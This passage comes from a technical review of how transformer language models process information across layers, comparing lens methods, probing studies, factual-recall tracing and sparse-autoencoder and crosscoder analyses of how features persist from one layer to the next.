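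| Fact of three tokens: second token | 20 |
| Fact of three tokens: third token | 12 |

In their example of a longer fact, the Statue of Liberty is in "New York City". Once "New" is in the text, "York" is much easier to predict. These figures cover only facts that the models got right. When the models gave a wrong fact, the second token of a two-token answer still appeared earlier than the first, but multi-token answers stopped needing more layers than single-token ones.

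As another check, Gupta and colleagues treated the top reading at an intermediate layer as the model's answer. At layer 10, this matched the final prediction almost twice as often for function words and punctuation as for content words. But the check uses the same lens as the original measurement, so it has the same bias towards common words. If the early reading is "the" for many different inputs, it will match whenever the final prediction is "the", even if the model has not yet worked anything out. Gupta and colleagues obtained similar results for the layer after which a token stays above a given rank, but this measure has the same problem, because a default reading that turns out to be right can keep its rank throughout.

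### Swapping activations between two tasks

Multiple-choice tasks give clearer evidence. Gupta and colleagues tested four tasks, including sentiment labelling and MMLU, which consists of exam questions with options A to D. The permitted answers typically rose to the top ranks in the first half of the model, and the readings favoured one option or another in the second half. On MMLU, Pythia-6.9B's readings favoured A in the middle layers, and on the sentiment task "positive" led on average until the last layer.

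They checked this division by activation patching, which doesn't depend on the lens. They ran Pythia-6.9B on a sentiment question, copied the activation at the last position before the answer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. When they patched a layer beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead.

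That depth closely matched the layer at which the tuned lens first ranked all the permitted answers above all other tokens. The two also matched in GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B, where "neutral" and lower-case letters held some of the top ranks until much later layers.

So by the middle layers, the stream at the answer position determines which kind of answer the model will give. The experiment doesn't show how it does this. The inserted vector might contain raised scores for "positive" and "negative", as expected under the refinement account, or a feature for "this is a sentiment task" that later layers use to compute the answer.

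### How much of the early guess comes from the lens?

A tuned lens can produce common words even when the stream at a layer contains no information about the next token. In that case, the lens would minimise its average KL divergence from the final outputs by predicting the average of those outputs for every input. Its top token would always be the model's most common prediction, and b(l) alone could produce it.

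Gupta and colleagues offer several arguments against such a bias. One is that common words dominate only in the early layers, even though they train the lens in the same way for every layer. But we would also expect this pattern if the common words came from the lens, because a lens would depend most on token frequencies where the stream contains the least information.

They also compared each token's average probability under each lens with its average in the final output. The tuned lens's averages matched the final output's, whereas the logit lens greatly underestimated the probability of common words in early layers. However, a lens that ignored its input and always returned the average output would pass this test perfectly.

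As their strongest control, they retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the training loss reduced by a factor of 1,000. In early layers, "the" was still the second most frequent top token, so the result is unlikely to come from overtraining on that one word. But the same b(l) is used for all tokens, and other common words still influenced it. If their unembedding vectors resemble that of "the", raising their scores would also raise the score of "the".

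The results also depend on the lens. With the logit lens, most of the top-ranked tokens in the early layers were outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failures in those layers.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined the two parts of the tuned lens, the matrix A(l) and the constant b(l), separately in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the layers, removing b(l) made the tuned lens's readings almost identical to those of the logit lens. A(l) was changing very little in those layers, so the tuned lens's advantage there came from b(l), which is the same for every input.

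If this also holds for Pythia-6.9B, much of its early "guess" comes from the lens, but not all of it. The token "the" makes up 4 to 5% of Wikipedia text. If it is about as common among the final predictions, a lens that always read "the" would be wrong around 95% of the time. The early readings of common words were wrong less often, almost 80% of the time, so the first layer contains some information about the next token, perhaps only which common word tends to follow the current one.

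### A lens that shows intermediate steps

Gurnee and colleagues read the stream with a third method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It measures how a small change in the stream at one layer alters the final stream at the same token and at later ones, averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J(l) = E[∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(l, t)], with t′ ≥ t

JLens(h(l)) = softmax(W_U · Norm(J(l) h(l)))

Here t and t′ are token positions. For example, if raising one entry of the stream by 1 at layer 10 typically raises the final score of "fox" by 2, the J-lens adds 2 to its score for "fox" for each unit of that entry, even if the model is about to output something else. The logit lens is the special case in which J(l) leaves the vector unchanged. Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens is not trained to match the model's output.

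The three lenses give different accounts of how the same computation develops across layers. Gurnee and colleagues use one prompt that requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red". They number layers by percentage of the model's depth.

| Lens | Top readings |
|---|---|
| Tuned lens | "red" from 38% onwards |
| Logit lens | Uninterpretable fragments below 58%, later "Mars", then "red" |
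| J-lens | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens readings suggest that the model reaches the answer early and only confirms it in the remaining layers, while the J-lens readings suggest that it reaches two intermediate results first. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the tuned lens can detect what kind of answer is due and return the most likely word of that kind. "Mars" did appear in some of the tuned lens readings, but at lower ranks.

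They chose this prompt to illustrate the weaknesses of the older lenses, so it is not a typical case. They also tested six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the other lenses did in all six sets, and the tuned lens did worse than the logit lens. On prompts with several steps, ablating the J-lens's direction for such a concept changed the output about twice as much as ablating either of the other lenses' directions. The tuned lens, however, was the most accurate at predicting the next token at every depth, and the J-lens was the least accurate through most of the network.

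Tuned-lens readings that change smoothly from layer to layer are weak evidence against composition. When Claude Opus 4.5 was given the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 and the answer 49 reached the top rank in the J-lens readings in that order.

The J-lens finds only concepts that are single tokens, and its readings are noisy in the first third of the model. Barez and colleagues add that its readings collapse towards the output in the last layers. Some of the early noise may come from the method. *U-Space* (2026) cites a variant, the R-lens, that limits how much error builds up as the calculation runs backwards through the layers, and gives less noisy readings of early layers. An average Jacobian is also only a linear approximation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) derives how nonlinear layers and unevenly distributed activations make it differ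 from the best linear reading.

### Readable information that later layers may not use

Later layers may not use the information that a lens extracts from the stream. Belrose and colleagues tested whether they do for the tuned lens by searching for the directions whose removal changed its readings most. They then removed the same directions from the stream at layer 18 of Pythia 410M and ran the remaining layers. The directions with the largest effects on the lens also tended to have the largest effects on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the same order). No direction had a strong effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

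Whether a model uses a concept can depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings whatever they asked it to do. They then swapped the "Spanish" and "French" components of the residual stream. The model now answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were much the same across eight passages.

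Accurate readings of the output are also a poor guide to where an intervention will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) looks for the layer of Gemma-2-2B where adding a vector is most effective at making the model give a chosen answer. The logit lens identified the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five kinds of task, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. On analogies, adding the vector at the layer chosen with the tuned lens had 8% of the effect of adding it at the best layer.

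### When later layers make the prediction worse

A layer-by-layer reading of the prediction that ends at the model's output must converge on it, so convergence alone doesn't show that the prediction is getting better. Belrose and colleagues gave several models prompts whose solved examples had wrong labels. In three of the models, accuracy under the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer. The later layers made the prediction less accurate even as it converged on the final output.

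*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) finds a milder version of this without misleading examples. Six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families predict sequences from an artificial random process whose correct probabilities are known. The tuned lens's readings were closest to those probabilities in the early to middle layers, and later layers moved them slightly away. The paper suggests that patterns learned from ordinary text dominate in the later layers, which would improve predictions on normal writing but don't fit the artificial process.

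## What does each range of layers contribute in a language model?

Before neural networks became dominant, language software usually analysed a sentence in a fixed series of steps. One program labelled each word's part of speech, another identified the grammatical structure, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. Each program in this pipeline used the output of those before it. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) argued in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that a transformer can learn the same order from plain text. They studied BERT, a Google model that is trained to fill in missing words and lets each token draw on the tokens on both sides of it.

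### How Tenney and colleagues located each step in BERT

Tenney and colleagues used eight labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a name refers to a place or an organisation, or whether two phrases refer to the same person. For each task, they trained a classifier on BERT's vectors for the words in question. They kept BERT's weights fixed so that training couldn't change its representations to suit the task. The classifier received no vectors from the rest of the sentence, so any information about the context had to come from BERT's vectors for those words.

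They located each task in two ways. In one, the classifier received a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers, and training chose the weights. If s(l) is the weight of layer l and the weights add up to 1, the centre of gravity is

C = Σ l · s(l)

In the other, they trained a series of classifiers, each with access to one more layer than the last. Let Δ(l) be the improvement in the score when layer l becomes available. The expected layer is the average layer, weighted by these improvements:

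E = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

Suppose that in a three-layer model, a part-of-speech classifier scores 80 using only the embeddings, then 90, 94 and 95 as layers 1, 2 and 3 are added. The improvements are 10, 4 and 1. E is the average layer number weighted by these improvements, so E = (1×10 + 2×4 + 3×1) / 15 = 1.4. If a coreference classifier, which identifies phrases that refer to the same thing, scores 60, 61, 65 and 80, then E = (1×1 + 2×4 + 3×15) / 20 = 2.7. The sums start at layer 1, so examples that the classifier gets right from the embeddings don't count.

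In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures put parts of speech first, then phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. The 12-layer version had the same general order, with each task at about the same relative depth. The larger model therefore seems to spread the same steps over more layers.

The two measures gave different locations for these steps, however. The largest improvements in score came in layers 1 to 7, while the highest weights were in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that a classifier can guess many easy examples from shallow statistics in the early layers, and only hard ones need the later layers. The expected layer is therefore an average over easy and hard examples, and not necessarily where BERT carries out the task. Syntax was easier to localise than meaning. For two of the semantic tasks, the weights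 were nearly uniform and the score improved gradually across almost all layers, which looks more like refinement than a separate step.

Individual sentences did not always follow the pipeline. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", "toronto" is a sports team. On their conference poster, Tenney and colleagues show that the classifiers for the 12-layer BERT settled on the word's semantic role, the thing that someone smoked, by layer 2 or 3. The classifiers changed its label from a place to an organisation only between layers 3 and 7. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the role helped to correct the label. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

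### Kinds of task or distances between words?

The tasks also differ in how far apart the relevant words are. A name usually consists of a few neighbouring tokens, whereas a pronoun can be far from the noun it refers to. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, it might resolve coreference in later layers for that reason alone. CNNs present a similar ambiguity because their receptive fields grow with depth.

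*Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First* (Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend, 2021) tested whether context length affects a task's expected layer, using seven tasks on the 12-layer BERT. The paper defines an example's context length as the distance between the first and last tokens that its label concerns. For four tasks, including coreference and semantic roles, the expected layer rose when the test included examples with longer contexts.

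Differences in context length can reverse the order of two tasks. Slobodkin and colleagues found that, within every range of context lengths, grammatical links had a lower expected layer than names. But links that spanned at least nine tokens had a higher expected layer than names that spanned three to five. By varying the mix of lengths for each task, they could produce 196 different orders of the seven tasks.

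Seven tasks can come in 5,040 orders, and most of these were impossible even with free choice of the lengths, so the kind of task evidently matters too. But the published order depends partly on which examples the test sets contain. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu and colleagues also re-examined the original evidence and found it inconclusive. Their own probe took account of token positions and random seeds, and they doubted that layer depth was the best way to explain how BERT works.

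### Syntax and meaning in newer models

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared sentences in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, without using trained classifiers. About 2,000 pairs had the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Each original sentence also had a paraphrase.

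Their measure compares nearest neighbours across two sets of paired sentences. For each original sentence, they found its nearest neighbour among the other originals and checked how close the partners of those two sentences were. They then repeated this starting from the partners. A score of 1 means the nearest neighbours always match, and 0 means the two sets are unrelated.

For sentences with matching syntax, the score stayed above 0.7 at every layer when the last six tokens were compared in order. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly lower only at the last layer. Meaning emerged later than syntax but didn't replace it. But the high syntax scores in the first layers may require little computation, because a word alone often reveals its part of speech. In BERT, a classifier identified 89% of parts of speech correctly from the embeddings.

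Acevedo and colleagues also averaged the vectors of sentences with the same syntax and removed the component along this average from each sentence's vector. They did the same for meaning, using the average vector of translations into six languages. Removing the meaning component did not significantly affect the syntax score, but removing the syntax component had a stronger effect on the meaning score. We might expect this asymmetry if the model builds meaning partly from syntax. But the experiment only compared vectors within a layer, so it did not test how the altered vectors would affect later layers.

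Some aspects of word meaning can be read from layers much earlier than the central ones. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, trained linear probes on the 28-layer Llama-3.2-3B, using very short texts.

| What the probe predicts | Example | Layers with the strongest results |
|---|---|---|
| A property of one object | Whether "An apple" is edible | 2–7 |
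| A relation between two objects | Whether the deer in "A leaf and a deer" would eat the leaf | 8–12 |
| An analogy among four objects | Whether a seed is to a tree as an egg is to a chicken | 10–15 |

To make the analogy test harder, Bogdan swapped the last two objects, so that the text compared a seed and a tree with a chicken and an egg. Both pairs still belong together, so a probe can detect the mistake only if the activations reflect how the pairs compare. Analogies peaked later than relations, which is better evidence of rising complexity than the order of the BERT tasks, because a relation involves two objects and an analogy involves two relations. But the peak was only slightly later, and the analogies came from only fifty sets of objects.

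When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after each text and probed the last word of the filler, the same simple properties became most readable in deeper layers. A late peak may therefore reflect distance from the text rather than a more abstract feature. In the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, the readability of relations and analogies peaked twice, around layers 12 to 16 and again around layers 25 to 33. A single hierarchy of increasing abstraction would not produce two peaks, although a large model could contain several hierarchies in parallel.

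Middle layers also often provide the most useful representations for tasks other than predicting the next token. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean and colleagues used vectors from different layers as input for tasks such as classifying texts, and middle layers often gave better results than the last one. The last layers may do worse because they prepare the prediction of the next token, which requires only some of the information about a passage.

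A model's internal vectors vary along more dimensions in the middle layers than in earlier or later ones, according to a study of five language models by Emily Cheng and colleagues, which Kowshik and Loftus (2024) summarise in *Transformer Stages*. Each vector had 4,096 entries, but the vectors at each layer lay close to a surface with only tens of dimensions. In the middle layers, probes for syntax and meaning improved, while those for surface features such as wording got worse. The peak in dimensions did not appear in untrained models or in trained models given random text.

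### Why a probe can succeed on a property that the model ignores

A probe has its own weights, so it can learn to use any direction that correlates with the right answer. If a layer only copies the identity of each word, a linear probe could still learn to identify edible things by adding up scores for "apple", "bread" and other foods, even if the model had no feature for "edible". Testing the probe on words it wasn't trained on makes this kind of success less likely, but a successful probe still doesn't show which directions later layers use.

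The opposite error is also possible. When a linear probe's accuracy falls in late layers, the information may still be there in a form the probe cannot decode. Tenney and colleagues mention both limits and recommend combining probes with behavioural tests.

Probe results don't always agree with other tests of a model. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) reports that syntax probes fail to explain how well models do on targeted syntax tests. The experiment that swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's residual stream also had a mixed result. The layer where a probe works best is a good place to look for a feature, but researchers have to change the feature there to find out whether the model uses it.

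### Four stages from tokens to predictions

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models work in four stages. They based this on probes and interventions in 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers.

| Stage | Proposed function | Signature |
|---|---|---|
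| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Attention focuses on nearby tokens; changes to the first layer ruin the output |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context | Probes improve, but readings of the next token remain uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Units that promote particular tokens appear, and readings approach the final output |
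| Residual sharpening | Removes unlikely candidates and obsolete features | Units that suppress particular tokens become common, and MLP outputs grow |

The interventions were deleting one layer at a time or swapping two neighbouring layers, without retraining. The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions, except after changes at the ends of the network. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models but not in GPT-2.

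The name "detokenization" refers to the way models split rare words into several tokens. In Pythia 2.8B, one attention head in layer 2 moves information from the earlier tokens of a word such as "refurbishments" to its last token. The head didn't show this pattern on unrelated tokens. More generally, attention focuses on nearby tokens in early layers and becomes less local with depth. Deleting the first layer damages the model, but this is weak evidence for a detokenization stage in particular. Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the embedding, so without it, all later layers receive unfamiliar input, whatever their function.

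The word "bank" illustrates feature engineering. It has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank", and a linear probe had to decide whether a word like this had the same meaning in two sentences. The probe's accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. Bogdan found an earlier peak for properties such as being edible. The two results are compatible because an apple is edible in nearly any sentence, whereas the model needs other words to tell which kind of bank is meant. Through the early and middle layers, the logit lens still assigned similar probabilities to many next tokens, so the representation of word meaning improved before the model settled on a prediction.

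From about halfway through the model, the readings became more certain and moved closer to the final output. Lad and colleagues also began to find prediction neurons there, which are MLP units that strongly raise the scores of a few tokens. They identified these units from the products of their output weights with the unembedding vectors, the same products Geva and colleagues used. Prediction neurons were most common at about 85% of the model's depth. The readings approached the final output fastest in roughly the layers where prediction neurons became more common, but the researchers did not remove these neurons to test whether they caused the change.

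To test whether prediction neurons work together, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token ended in "-ing". Probes that combined several of these neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. They take this as evidence for ensembling, but it is not strong evidence. A probe with several useful inputs should usually beat a probe with one, and the probes had an easier task than the model, which has to choose among all tokens.

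In roughly the last tenth of the layers, suppression neurons, which strongly lower the scores of a few tokens, increasingly replaced prediction neurons. The length of the MLPs' output vectors increased towards the end in all 16 models. Repeating a block of five layers in the second half of a model made its predictions more certain. Repeating layers at around 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark results, so the added certainty was not just overconfidence.

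### Why stages in order may not form a hierarchy

Sequential refinement and hierarchical feature extraction both allow for a sequence of stages, but in a hierarchy the later stages must also use what the earlier ones produced. The order of the stages does not establish this dependence. The residual stream still carries information about the original tokens in late layers, so a prediction neuron could respond to a familiar pair of words without using any feature from the middle layers. Deleting one layer at a time does not show whether later stages depend on earlier ones, since the other layers in a stage may compensate. A better test would disable all the layers that build a particular feature and check whether the predictions thought to depend on it fail.

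Lad and colleagues also examined MLP outputs after swapping adjacent layers in Pythia 1.4B and GPT2-XL. In the feature-engineering stage, when a layer moved one place earlier, its MLP output was closer to the usual output of the layer it replaced than to its own. We would expect this if neighbouring layers correct the same features and each layer's output depends on what is still missing. In the prediction stage, MLP outputs mostly stayed the same after a swap, and they were nearly at right angles to those of neighbouring layers. Lad and colleagues interpret this as specialisation, but it also fits ensemble averaging.

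This resembles Greff and colleagues' proposal that levels of abstraction in image networks correspond to groups of layers, with refinement inside each group. But the boundaries are less clear in transformers. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that several stages can occur in the same layer and that tokens may follow different paths. Abstraction also stops rising before the end, because the last two stages turn abstract features back into specific tokens. Bogdan's probes for properties of single objects improved again in the final layers, which he attributes to the same change.

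### How a fact moves through the layers

Experiments on factual recall come closer to showing that one stage depends on another. To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model has to combine a subject (the Eiffel Tower) with a relation (the city where something is). In *Locating and editing factual associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues studied such prompts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored activations from the undisturbed run one at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability each one recovered.

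In GPT2-XL, restoring an activation helped most at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where MLPs carried most of the effect, and at the last token of the prompt in late layers, where attention mattered more. Restoring the middle-layer activation at the subject is enough to recover some of the answer, so the information about the subject there affects the output and isn't just readable by a probe.

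Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out how the information gets from one place to the other in *Dissecting recall of factual associations in auto-regressive language models*. They blocked attention between chosen tokens over a range of layers and recorded when this destroyed the answer. They describe three steps:

1. **Enrichment of the subject.** MLPs in the early layers add many attributes of the subject to its last token. For the Eiffel Tower, these might include Paris, France and iron.
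2. **Transfer of the relation.** Attention moves information about the relation to the last token of the prompt, which now represents that a city is due.
3. **Extraction of the attribute.** In later layers, attention from the last token picks out the attribute that fits the relation, in this case Paris.

The third step is composition as defined in the first section, because attention can only extract "Paris" from the subject's position if earlier layers have put it there. The first step can still involve refinement, because many MLPs contribute to the subject's vector and deleting one might only make it a little less complete.

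Facts in the prompt can compete with facts that the model learned in training. Kowshik and Loftus summarise *Competition of Mechanisms*, a study of prompts that state a false attribute of a subject before the model has to name the true one. In the early layers, information about the true answer was mainly at the subject, and information about the false one was mainly at the false attribute. The two competed in later layers, mostly through attention, and the model usually gave the false answer. A few attention heads favoured the true answer, mainly by suppressing the false one. Strengthening two attention weights in GPT-2 small, or three in Pythia-6.9B, raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%.

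## Do features persist across layers or give way to new ones?

Under refinement, the features at one layer should reappear at the next with corrected values, while a hierarchy should produce new features that depend on the old ones. Researchers test this by listing the features at each layer and checking which ones match across layers, and the result depends on how they choose to list and match them.

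### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder takes the stream vector h at one layer, converts it into a much longer list of activations z, and rebuilds h from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is the feature's strength at that token. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. In the TopK version, it keeps only the k largest. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights over many tokens to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖², while the language model's weights stay fixed. Versions without TopK add a penalty for active features.

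Suppose the residual stream is a vector with two entries, and the autoencoder's dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the vector (1.2, 1.6) from the first two features with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or from the third alone with strength 2. Sparsity favours using the third because it requires only one active feature. An autoencoder may therefore devote a feature to a frequent combination, so the features it learns depend on the training text and the dictionary size as well as on the transformer.

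### Matching by direction or by activity

Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder on each layer, so feature 12 at one layer has nothing to do with feature 12 at the next. They can match features by the cosine between their directions, which needs no data, or by the correlation between their activations over many tokens. The two can disagree, as in this made-up example:

| Feature | Direction | Activations on four tokens | Cosine with A | Correlation with A |
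|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, layer 5 | (1, 0) | 2, 0, 0, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B, layer 6 | (0.8, 0.6) | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| C, layer 6 | (0, 1) | 4, 0, 0, 4 | 0 | 1 |

Feature A continues as feature B if we match features by direction, and as feature C if we match them by activity. B might be a more selective version of A, while C responds to the same tokens as A but points in an unrelated direction.

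Correlation ignores a change of scale, so doubling a feature's strength on every token leaves it at 1. Corrections that differ between tokens lower it. If a layer adds corrections that are unrelated to the feature's current value and have ρ times its spread, the correlation between the old and new values is

r = 1 / √(1 + ρ²)

A correction with a third of the feature's spread lowers the correlation r to about 0.95, so a strict threshold can count a refined feature as a new one.

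### How many features last from one layer to the next

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched features across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small by correlation. They used an autoencoder with 24,576 features at each layer and computed the correlations over 10 million tokens. Two features counted as a match if their correlation was at least 0.95, a threshold the researchers chose by judging whether the automatic descriptions of paired features seemed equivalent. By this rule, more than half of the features at each layer appeared or disappeared, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. Others lasted for several layers, such as a feature for panic and anxiety that continued from layer 0 to layer 5 with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99.

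Some new features looked like combinations of earlier ones. When a feature for Estonia was active at layer 2, two features at layer 1 were almost always active too, one for places in the Baltic region and one mainly for place names. Balcells and colleagues compare this to an AND gate, but they measured only how often the earlier features accompanied the later one. They did not check whether the two together were enough to activate it, as an AND gate requires. Other features became more specialised. One at layer 2 responded to "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a related one at layer 4 responded to evidence in court. The layer 4 feature could be new or a refined version of the layer 2 feature.

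A feature may also go unmatched because the next layer's autoencoder failed to learn it. In that case, the feature should appear in the part of the stream that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Balcells and colleagues looked for missing features there and found no sign of them, but they searched only along each feature's old direction. They would have missed any feature that had moved to a new direction, like C in the example.

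Even two autoencoders trained on the same layer learn different sets of features if they start from different random weights. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) distinguishes stable features, which have a counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every other run, from unstable ones, which have no such counterpart in any other run. To interpret a turnover of 50% between layers, we would need to know the turnover between two such runs on a single layer.

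Features tend to look more persistent across layers when they are matched by direction. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) pairs all the features of two layers one to one, minimizing the total squared difference between their directions. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky et al., 2025) reports that the earlier paper found most features in the stream change relatively little across layers. But a one-to-one pairing gives every feature a partner even when the match is poor. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly notes that when two autoencoders are compared, a feature's best match can be unambiguous while the cosine is only moderate.

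*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) matched features by direction in transformers trained on gene activity in single cells, and found the opposite. Only 2–3% of features at any layer matched one at the neighbouring layer, and 98.2% of those at layer 0 lasted for three layers or fewer. The few that lasted longer rarely corresponded to known biology. The paper concludes that the model rebuilds its biological features at every layer. These results show that a residual stream does not guarantee many matches, although they do not come from language models.

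### Where a feature comes from

Laptev and colleagues also asked which part of a layer produces each feature. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and used separate autoencoders for the residual stream, the MLP outputs and the attention outputs. For each feature active after a layer, they found the closest match by cosine similarity in the residual stream before the layer, another in the MLP output and a third in the attention output. They then checked which of the three matches were active at the same token.

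| Active match | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Only in the earlier stream | The layer passed the feature on |
| In the earlier stream and a sublayer's output | The layer processed an existing feature |
| Only in a sublayer's output | The layer created the feature |
| None | Unexplained, or "from nowhere" |

The unexplained features were the largest group overall. Everything in the residual stream has a source, so these features must result from poor matches, chance activations, or several smaller vectors that form a recognisable feature only when added together.

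Unexplained features were most prominent in layers 0 to 5. The proportions were fairly steady from layers 6 to 15. From layer 16 on, the layers passed on more features unchanged, and after layer 18 the MLPs created fewer new ones. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar division into three ranges.

This seems to contradict the 80% turnover in the later layers of GPT-2 small. However, the two studies used different models and different rules for deciding whether a feature persists. Laptev and colleagues count a feature as passed on if its closest earlier match is active at all, whereas Balcells and colleagues require the activations of the two features to rise and fall together almost perfectly. Both results would occur if late layers refined existing features by adjusting their strength without creating new directions. Applying both rules to one model would test this.

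It is also hard to tell whether an individual feature is refined or new. In a chain of matched features about particle physics, a layer 7 feature had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with an earlier residual stream feature for dark matter. Laptev and colleagues describe the layer 7 feature as an existing one that the MLP processed, but its similarity to the earlier feature is so weak that it could equally count as new.

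Long chains of matches can also drift from one subject to another, because small differences between features add up. A cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18°, so five such steps in the same direction would leave the last feature at right angles to the first. In one chain, a feature for London at layer 12 led back to features for fashion in earlier layers. The chain may have drifted, but the link may also be real, because earlier researchers had found that strongly amplifying the London feature made the model write about fashion and exhibitions.

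To test whether the links are causal, Laptev and colleagues subtracted a feature's matches from the stream or the sublayer outputs and checked whether the feature disappeared at the end of the layer. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, but in most cases they had to remove all the active matches to eliminate the feature. This test is weak for features that the layer only passes on, because deleting a vector before it is copied also deletes the copy.

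The mix of feature types can also change gradually across layers. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares each feature's weights in Llama-3.1-8B with the vectors for input and output tokens. Features that respond to a coherent group of input tokens were common in early layers and became rarer with depth. Features that promote a coherent group of output tokens were almost absent at first and became more common.

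### One dictionary for all layers

Training a single autoencoder on all layers avoids the matching step. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did this, mainly for Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They treated the stream vector at each layer as a separate training example, so a feature has the same direction at every layer. They expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on.

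To measure this, they treated each feature's activations as a distribution over layers and computed its variance. If a feature is active at layer 2 for one token and equally active at layer 6 for another, the variance is 4 over both tokens but zero for each token alone. If the feature were equally active at both layers for the same token, the variance for that token would also be 4.

Over 10 million tokens, the variance in the layer at which a single feature was active averaged 54–88% of the variance for all features together, so most features were active at many layers. But for a single token, the variance was only about 1–10% of the same feature's variance over all tokens. A typical feature was therefore active at one or a few layers for any given token, and those layers varied from token to token.

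This is surprising if a residual stream carries features forward. Features may change direction as they move through the model, which would hide them from an autoencoder with fixed directions. Lawson and colleagues tested this explanation by first applying the tuned lens, which converts each layer's vectors into a form closer to the last layer's. Activity for a single token then spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained.

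The autoencoder's design may also contribute. It kept only the 32 strongest features at each layer and rescaled every vector to the same variance. An unchanged feature could therefore drop out of the top 32 as the stream grows, even though the stream still contains it.

### Crosscoders let a feature change direction

A crosscoder reads several layers together and gives each feature a separate direction at each of them. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it as

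f = ReLU(Σ W_enc(l) h(l) + b_enc)

ĥ(l) = W_dec(l) f + b_dec(l)

where the sum covers all layers and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. A feature has a single activation per token, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild every layer. Training minimises the squared errors at all layers plus a penalty for each active feature, equal to its activation times the total length of its directions. Two layers share a feature if it is useful for rebuilding both, even along different directions.

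Crosscoders were designed partly to simplify attribution graphs, which trace how features cause one another. Suppose two features are present at five successive layers, and a third, computed from them, is present at the last three of those layers. Training a separate autoencoder on each layer would give 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features, while an ideal crosscoder would give three.

Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder achieved a substantially lower loss, though in large training runs it needed about twice as much computation to reach the same loss as the autoencoders. So the layers contain much of the same information, and separate autoencoders use many of their features to repeat it. This doesn't show that later layers improve the repeated features, because the crosscoder would have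 the same advantage if the layers only copied them.

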